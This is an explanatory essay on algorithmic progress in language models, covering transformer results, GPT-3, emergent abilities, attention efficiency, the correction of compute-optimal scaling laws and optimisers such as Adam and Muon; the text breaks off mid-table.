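Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters for 12 hours on eight GPUs, and a big one with 213 million parameters for three and a half days. Some of the earlier systems they compared against were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

| System | English–German BLEU | Compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Compute (FLOP) |
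|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 39.92 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 40.56 | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.29 | $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 38.1 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 41.8 | $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

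In translation into German, the base transformer beat the best earlier single model with a sixth of the training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least 6. This figure is rough because the FLOP counts are estimated from training time and chip speed, and the older teams may not have been trying to save compute. In translation into French, the base model scored below all the earlier systems in the table. The big model's French score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and results table but 41.0 in one passage of the text. The lower score would put it slightly behind the best ensemble.

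These were very good results, but they hardly looked like the start of a new era. The big model beat the best German ensemble by 2 points, while adding attention to recurrent networks had brought gains of 5 to 9 points, though over weaker baselines. The only other task in the paper was working out the grammatical structure of sentences. The transformer did well with little tuning, but it scored 91.3 to another network's 91.7 when both used only the standard training data. With extra data it scored 92.7, still below the 93.3 that another version of that network had reached.

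### From GPT to GPT-3

Researchers next pretrained transformers on ordinary text. In 2018 OpenAI trained GPT, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next token, and Google trained BERT to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Developers then fine-tuned such a model for a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success started a "gold rush" of ever larger language models.

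| Model | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | about 100 million |
| BERT | 2018 | about 300 million |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion |

Fine-tuning requires a new set of labelled examples for each task. OpenAI's researchers wanted to avoid this by describing the task in the model's input. In few-shot prompting, the input contains some worked examples (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3) followed by a new question, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. Early results with GPT-2 were discouraging. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. On CoQA, a test of conversations about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned systems.

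GPT-3 used nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, more than 100 times as many parameters and, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), 300 billion tokens of training text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report these scores:

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |

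The 71.2% was a record for systems that answer without looking anything up, including those fine-tuned for the task. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that readers had trouble telling from ones written by people. But fine-tuned systems stayed ahead on CoQA and, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes, on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. Some test questions may have been in GPT-3's training text, although Brown and colleagues checked for this and found little effect on most scores.

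To measure the effect of size, OpenAI also trained seven smaller versof GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters. Average performance across 42 tests rose fairly smoothly with size. Few-shot performance rose faster than performance without examples, so the larger models made better use of the examples in their input.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) and transformers on the same text and compared their losses at different positions in a 1,024-token input. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the beginning, but did worse on later ones.

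This helps explain why the 2017 results gave so little warning. Sentences in translation tests are perhaps 30 tokens long, and the transformer's advantage is smallest at short lengths. Few-shot prompting depends on information hundreds of tokens back, where the advantage is large. The comparison also matches models by number of parameters, so it leaves out the training time a transformer saves by spreading its work over many more chips. Gundlach and colleagues later measured how the advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 10 to 50 at large scale, but its own experiments used only a 165-million-parameter model.

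### Do abilities appear abruptly?

GPT-3's average scores rose smoothly with size, but scores on some individual tasks did not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

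| Ability | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 family | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

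The last case shows how hard it was to predict progress. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, and Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be that it processes text only from left to right. They suggested training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same left-to-right design and about eight times the compute.

Training methods can show the same pattern. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at roughly 100 billion. Anyone who had tried it on a small model would have had good reason to give up, although another team soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

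Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the abruptness often comes from how the task is scored. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the model's loss per token, $\ell$. The model gets one token right with probability $p = e^{-\ell}$ and, if errors are independent, all ten right with probability $p^{10}$.

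| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.95 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.49 | 61% |

The accuracy per token rises steadily. But on a test of 100 questions that gives credit only for perfect answers, the two smallest models would almost certainly both score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly at around a billion parameters. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but their measurements broadly fit this pattern. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the abrupt rise disappeared. When they used many more test questions, even the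 small models were slightly better than chance at getting the whole answer right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on it appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other required the model to rank the right option first in a multiple-choice question. The paper also produced "emergence" in small image networks, for instance by counting a set of handwritten digits as correct only if the network classified every digit correctly.

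This reply explains a lot, especially in arithmetic, but all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In the invented example, a user gets a correct answer 2% of the time from one model and 37% of the time from a model 100 times larger, which is a big practical change however smooth the loss. Knowing that a smooth curve exists also doesn't mean that anyone can forecast from it. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use this to predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

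Some evidence also suggests that thresholds can remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. On MMLU, a Chinese exam test and two sets of mathematics problems, all the models performed at chance level until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size. On the two exam tests, the researchers found the same threshold when they measured the probability a model gave to the right option, which is a continuous measure. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so multiplying probabilities over many tokens can't explain the threshold there. Once the loss fell below 2.2, however, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping.

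Other work points the same way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training runs that differ only in their random starting point but split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the question as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases are mirages, not that language models can't have emergent abilities. They find one hypothesis interesting that would reconcile the two sides. If models learn many separate skills, each at a different model size, then each skill could appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

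Whichever side is right, GPT-3's new abilities came with hardly any change to GPT-2's architecture. Developers can therefore produce a sudden gain in capability just by scaling up an old idea.

### Making long inputs affordable

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 words of English. One might expect the quadratic cost of attention to be what stopped OpenAI from allowing more, but at that length it was a minor expense. Using the operation counts in Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of attention's length-dependent work to the rest of a transformer's work is about

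$$\frac{n}{12\,m}$$

With $n = 2{,}048$ and GPT-3's $m = 12{,}288$, this comes to 1.4%. The two would be equal only at about 147,000 tokens, but memory became a problem at much shorter lengths.

A model that is generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new one. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads and with keys and values of length 128. At two bytes per number, that is

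$$96 \times 96 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 \approx 4.7 \text{ million bytes}$$

for every token. An input of 100,000 tokens would take 472 gigabytes, more than several high-end GPUs can hold, and the chips would have to read all of it again for each new token.

Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, gives each head its own queries but makes all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In a model of GPT-3's shape, this reduces the stored data 96-fold, to about 5 gigabytes for the same input. Josephson recounts that the benefit was not obvious at first because the early tests used small models in which memory was not a serious constraint. Later large models such as PaLM and Falcon used it. Josephson puts its compute-equivalent gain in training at 1, meaning no gain, but that measure misses the memory savings.

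Sharing keys and values across attention heads makes the answers somewhat worse. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post whose author claims no expertise, later variants recovered most of the lost quality while still using little memory. In grouped-query attention, small groups of heads share keys and values. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version from which the model can reconstruct them.

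FlashAttention, from 2022, deals with a different memory problem. For 100,000 tokens, the table of attention scores has 10 billion entries for every head in every layer. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its processors. The standard method wrote the whole table to the main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit in the fast memory and keeps only running totals, so it never has to store the full list of weights. In the "barked" example, the total of the exponentials goes from 1 to 8.39 to 11.11 as each token comes in, and the weighted sum of the values goes from $(10, 0)$ to $(10, 73.9)$ to $(37.2, 101.1)$. Dividing the last sum by the last total gives $(3.3,\ 9.1)$, the same output as before. According to the forum post, this sped up some training set-ups threefold and others by less.

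### Alternatives to full attention

Neither technique removes the quadratic growth, which dominates once inputs reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Linear attention does remove it. If we leave out the softmax, the output for a query $q$ is a sum over earlier tokens $j$ that we can rearrange:

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^T\Big)\, q$$

The part in brackets is a matrix of fixed size. The model updates it once per token and can then discard that token's key and value, so total computation grows in proportion to the text's length while memory use stays constant. This makes the model a recurrent network with a matrix as its hidden state, though it can still be trained in parallel. It also brings back the old bottleneck, because a fixed-size matrix can't keep every detail of an arbitrarily long text. Hybrid models try to combine this efficiency with better recall of detail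 by using full attention in only some layers. Jamba, for example, combines transformer layers with layers of Mamba, another design with a fixed-size state.

There is little public evidence about how capable or widely used these designs are in 2026. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) claims that a redesigned LSTM can compete with transformers while using compute that rises only linearly with the length of the input. If so, the weakness Kaplan and colleagues found belonged to the LSTMs of their time, not to recurrent networks in general. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that all models of the day used the basic transformer with tweaks. Some leading closed models may well have become hybrids since then without outsiders knowing.

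### The lags

The transformer had a research lag of three years, from the 2017 paper to GPT-3. The lag is zero if measured to the translation record, and one year if measured to BERT. Attention itself had a lag of six years, from Bahdanau's system to GPT-3. The adoption lag was practically zero, because developers had already switched to transformers for being better and faster on ordinary tasks. By 2020, when the design's larger effect arrived, the largest language models were already transformers. Multi-query attention took about three years to reach a leading model, PaLM.

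## Model size against data: the 2020 scaling law and its correction in 2022

A model a third of GPT-3's size, trained on three times as much text, would have needed the same compute and would probably have been better. But the best evidence at the time, a scaling law (a formula fitted to the results of many training runs), implied that most extra compute should go into larger models, and developers broadly followed it for two years. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a different law and used it to train Chinchilla, which beat a model four times its size.

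### The trade-off

With $N$ for a model's parameters and $D$ for its training tokens, the usual approximation for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Backpropagation takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with input length, which is small at GPT-3's input length.

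With $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, developers can therefore train a trillion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, or anything in between. The larger model would stop training long before it had learned all it could, while the smaller one would run out of capacity. The best choice lies between these extremes, and developers use a scaling law to estimate where.

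Kaplan and colleagues looked for it in 2020 with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models reached a given loss after fewer tokens, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop early. Their rule was

$$N \propto C^{0.73} \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

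Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, list what developers built in the following two years:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
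| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best trade-off between model size and amount of training text in three ways. In the easiest to picture, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes with it, giving the smaller ones more text. The graph of final loss against model size was U-shaped, and its lowest point showed the best size for that budget. Across nine budgets, the best size grew as $C^{0.49}$, where $C$ is compute. Another method, which used the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, gave $C^{0.50}$. So model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger.

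The remaining method was to fit a formula to all the runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that no model can get below. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained Gopher. Under the new rule, the best model size for the same compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, so Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at the top of that range. The predicted losses below use the formula with the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024): $E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

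| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, $6ND$ (FLOP) | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Extra loss from too few parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from too little text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench (62 tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

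Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly, but its additional training data lowers it by more. By the same formula, a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

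The loss fell by only 0.03, but the MMLU score rose by 7.6 points. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to rise by 6.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023, so Chinchilla's lead over Gopher equalled a little over a year of expected progress. Not all of that lead came from the new proportions of model size to data. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser and kept a more precise copy of its weights, and these changes clearly helped in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. A smaller comparison with matched settings better isolates the effect of the proportions. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule recommends 4.68 billion parameters and the 2022 rule 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

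### What went wrong in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues excluded two parts of a language model from its parameter count: the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and the last layer, which turns the final list into a probability for every token. They did this because the loss then followed a cleaner trend. They also left the last layer's computation out of their compute figures. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that layer is large even in a tiny network.

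Two of the shapes in their paper show how uneven the effect was:

| Layers and width | Parameters they counted | Last layer, which they left out | Share left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 128 | 0.39 million | 6.4 million | 94% |
| 48 layers, width 1,600 | 1,475 million | 80 million | 5% |

By the full count, the second model is about 230 times larger than the first. By the 2020 count, it is 3,750 times larger. Suppose each is the best model for its budget and the true exponent is 0.5, so that the second needs $230^2$, or about 52,000, times as much compute. Leaving out the last layer multiplies both ratios by about 16, and the apparent exponent becomes

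$$\frac{\log 3{,}750}{\log (52{,}000 \times 16)} \approx 0.60$$

The undercount also makes small models appear to need less compute than they do. This favours them at small compute budgets, so the best model size seems to grow even faster as budgets rise. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) worked out the full effect by generating artificial training runs from Hoffmann's formula, leaving out the embedding parameters, keeping to the model sizes of the 2020 paper and fitting a new rule. The resulting exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020.

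Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead repeated the 2020 experiment and corrected it step by step. They started from 0.88, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before a correction for batch size (the amount of text behind each adjustment of the parameters) brought it down to 0.73. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text:

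| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate lowered over each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each model, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The learning rate sets how far each step adjusts the parameters. In a warmup, developers raise it gradually from near zero. The 2020 warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have used less text than that in all of their training, so they needed extra text just to finish the warmup. The batches were also too large for small models, which finished training after only a few hundred steps. Both problems made small models seem to need a lot of text, so the need for text seemed to grow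 slowly as models got larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the failure to lower the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run's length. Such a schedule does reduce the loss, but Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 without one, and Pearce and Song also found that it barely changed the best balance of model size and data. The two papers disagree on how much the missing parameters alone explain, partly because they start from different versions of the 2020 result.

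### A mistake in the correction

The 2022 paper also contained a faulty fit. Its formula for the loss implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs. When they fitted the formula again to these data, it also gave about 20.

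The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed. This early stop also explains why the paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding another exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate.

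These errors didn't change the main conclusion, and later work mostly supports it. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found 20 tokens per parameter nearly optimal on a different collection of text, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice held under various changes to the analysis. But the best ratio isn't fixed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better text favoured larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. The formula may also be replaced, since one proposed in *Skaling* (2026) predicted the losses of larger models with about a third of the error on one set of runs.

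### Why the mistake was cheap at first

Suppose the 2020 and 2022 rules agree at some small budget, and a developer then follows the 2020 rule as budgets grow. The refitted formula shows how much compute this wastes:

| Growth in budget | Model too large by a factor of | Compute-equivalent gain from switching rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
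| 100,000 | 14 | 9.3 |

The penalty starts small because a slightly oversized model gains almost as much from its extra size as it loses from training on less text. As the model grows further past the best size, each increase does more harm. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares the two laws differently and puts the gain from the correction at a factor of 1.75 for models on GPT-2's scale and 4 for those on PaLM's. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it stays below 10 over much of the range that developers use. The exact numbers depend on the formulas, but the gain varies with scale in all three calculations.

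In the 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their trends contradicted each other at around $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{12}$ tokens, because models following their rule would train on too little text to reach the predicted losses. The trends crossed at about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and Gopher's budget was well within that range. They wrote that their laws must break down by that point, but conjectured that it might be where transformers reached their best possible performance.

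Because loss changes little near the best model size, the mistake also took a lot of compute to find. At $10^{21}$ FLOP, a model twice the best size has a loss only about 0.015 higher, on a total of about 2.3. A poorly chosen learning rate can easily hide a difference that small. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore needed several runs at each compute budget, up to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and then a final test that used as much compute as training Gopher.

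In hindsight, much less compute would have been enough. Porian and colleagues' final experiment used about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per collection of text, less than a 3,000th of Chinchilla's training compute, and predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15% of the size DeepMind chose. But they had to tune the settings first, which took slightly more compute than the experiment, and they already knew the answer they were trying to explain. All the problems they identified fade as models grow, so larger runs were the surest way for a team that didn't know about those problems to get the right answer.

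### Training past the optimal ratio

Developers now routinely ignore the ratio of 20. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a popular model also has to run for millions of users, at about $2N$ FLOP per token. If the model will process $T$ tokens over its lifetime, the total is

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 6ND + 2NT$$

By the refitted formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take $7.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 30% more than Chinchilla, but running it would cost half as much. The smaller model would be cheaper overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. This can't go on forever, because with fewer than about 11 billion parameters the formula never reaches Chinchilla's loss, however much text the model reads. (Newer small models can still do better than that on many tasks, since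 their text and training methods have improved.)

The case for training smaller models on more data is stronger when a system spends more compute on each answer. If the system generates many attempts and chooses among them, a smaller model uses less compute on every attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that it is best for such a system to use a small model trained well past the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites gains even beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

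Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, or about 290 per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) shows how much further others have gone. It collected the figures for 257 base models and reports these medians for models that use all their parameters for every token:

| Size of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
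| Below 1 billion | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |

Even the largest group has ten times the 2022 ratio. The sample includes only models whose developers publish both model size and the amount of training data, so we can probably infer little from it about the biggest closed models.

### The lags

The 2022 rule had no research lag, since Hoffmann and colleagues published it together with Chinchilla. If the idea is defined more broadly as fitting a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, the lag was two years, and developers used the wrong rule for most of that time. The adoption lag was about a year. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter, but by 2023 Cerebras was training a family of models on 20 tokens per parameter and Meta had used far more. Switching was easy because it required only more text and a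 smaller model, with no new architecture or hardware.

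## Optimisers: from Adam to Muon

Backpropagation gives the direction in which each parameter should move, and the optimiser sets how far it moves. For most of the past decade, developers of language models used Adam or its variant AdamW, which DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements, often claiming to halve the compute needed for training. Muon, introduced in 2024, was the first to replace AdamW in several leading models.

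### Gradient descent and momentum

The simplest optimiser multiplies each parameter's gradient $g_t$ by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts the result:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Computing the exact gradient would require a pass through the whole training set at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random batch of examples. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical random error in the estimate.

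SGD is slow when some gradients are much larger than others. Suppose the error is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, which is smallest when both parameters are 0, and both start at 1. The gradients are then 100 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, $a$ reaches 0 in one step, but $b$ moves only 1% of the way and takes about 460 steps to reach 0.01. A larger learning rate would move $b$ faster, but above 0.02, $a$ overshoots 0 by more at each step and the error grows without limit.

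Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a gradient that alternates between $+10$ and $-10$ averages out to about $\pm 0.5$, while a steady gradient of 1 stays at 1. The optimiser therefore makes progress in consistent directions and oscillates less. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet with SGD and momentum.

### Adam and AdamW

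Adam also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, and divides by its square root:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Both averages start at 0 and are too small at first, which the divisions by $1-\beta^t$ correct. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Here is the first step for the two parameters above, with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and a learning rate of 0.01:

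| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100 | 1 |
| $m_1$ | 10 | 0.1 |
| $v_1$ | 10 | 0.001 |
| $\hat m_1$ | 100 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ | 100 | 1 |
| Adam's step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SGD's step | 1 | 0.01 |

The hundredfold difference between the gradients has disappeared from the steps. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) lists among the method's advantages that rescaling a parameter's gradients doesn't change its steps. Later steps also depend on how consistent the gradients are. If the next gradient for $a$ were $-100$, the two gradients would nearly cancel in the average, and the next step would be only about 0.0005. If the gradient for $b$ stayed at 1, its step would still be 0.01.

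*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes Adam as roughly a combination of two earlier methods, momentum and RMSprop, the second of which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Adam needs extra memory because it stores two additional numbers for every parameter. At four bytes per number, that comes to 1.4 terabytes for a model of GPT-3's size.

AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced in 2017, changes how Adam handles weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step so that none grows too large. Developers had usually added the shrinkage to the gradient, but Adam then divides it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the rest of the gradient, so $a$ would decay a hundred times more weakly than $b$. AdamW subtracts $\eta\lambda w_t$ separately, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay, so every parameter shrinks by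 the same proportion.

### Whether transformers need Adam

SGD with momentum was good enough for image networks, but it usually did much worse than Adam on language models. One explanation is that most words are rare, so the parameters tied to them get few useful gradients, which Adam scales up. Other explanations concern how much steeper the error is in some directions than in others, as in the two-parameter example.

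In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained transformers with Adam and with SGD with momentum, tuning each thoroughly. With small batches, SGD with momentum could perform about as well as Adam. The usual explanations for Adam's advantage don't easily account for this result, since rare words are just as rare when the batches are small.

So transformers don't strictly need Adam, but developers of large models can't easily use small batches. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, which took about a million steps according to *Dion* (2025). With batches of 16,000 tokens, training would have taken about a billion sequential steps, each with much less work to divide among the chips. Adam's practical advantage may largely be that it lets developers use many chips at once.

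### Orthogonalising the update

Adam treats every weight separately, but the weights of a layer form a matrix that acts on the layer's whole input. Suppose the averaged gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by the input $(1, 1)$ gives $(10, 10)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -2)$. An SGD step along $M$ would therefore change the layer's response to the first input five times as much as its response to the second.

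| Optimiser | Update, before the learning rate | Change for input $(1,1)$ | Change for input $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | $\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(10,10)$ | $(2,-2)$ |
| Adam, first step | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(2,2)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Orthogonalised | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $(1,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |

Adam makes the four entries equal, so the layer learns nothing about the second input. Orthogonalising makes the two responses equal instead. Any matrix can be written as $M = U\Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ holds its singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along perpendicular directions. Here they are 10 and 2. Orthogonalising sets every singular value to 1, which leaves $UV^T$.

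Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018, does something close to this. It keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^T$ and $R$ of $G^TG$, where $G$ is the gradient matrix, and uses the update

$$L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

If the averages contain only the current gradient, the result is exactly $UV^T$. With $G = M$, the formula multiplies the singular value 10 by $100^{-1/4} \approx 0.316$ twice and the singular value 2 by $4^{-1/4} \approx 0.707$ twice, so both become 1. But Shampoo has to store the two extra matrices and compute their inverse fourth roots, which is awkward.

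Keller Jordan and colleagues avoided both with Muon, which orthogonalises the momentum matrix by Newton–Schulz iteration. The method divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above 1, and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^T)X + c\,(XX^T)^2X$$

Each round replaces every singular value $x$ with $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$ and leaves the directions alone. With $a = 2$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, the example goes as follows:

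| Round | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
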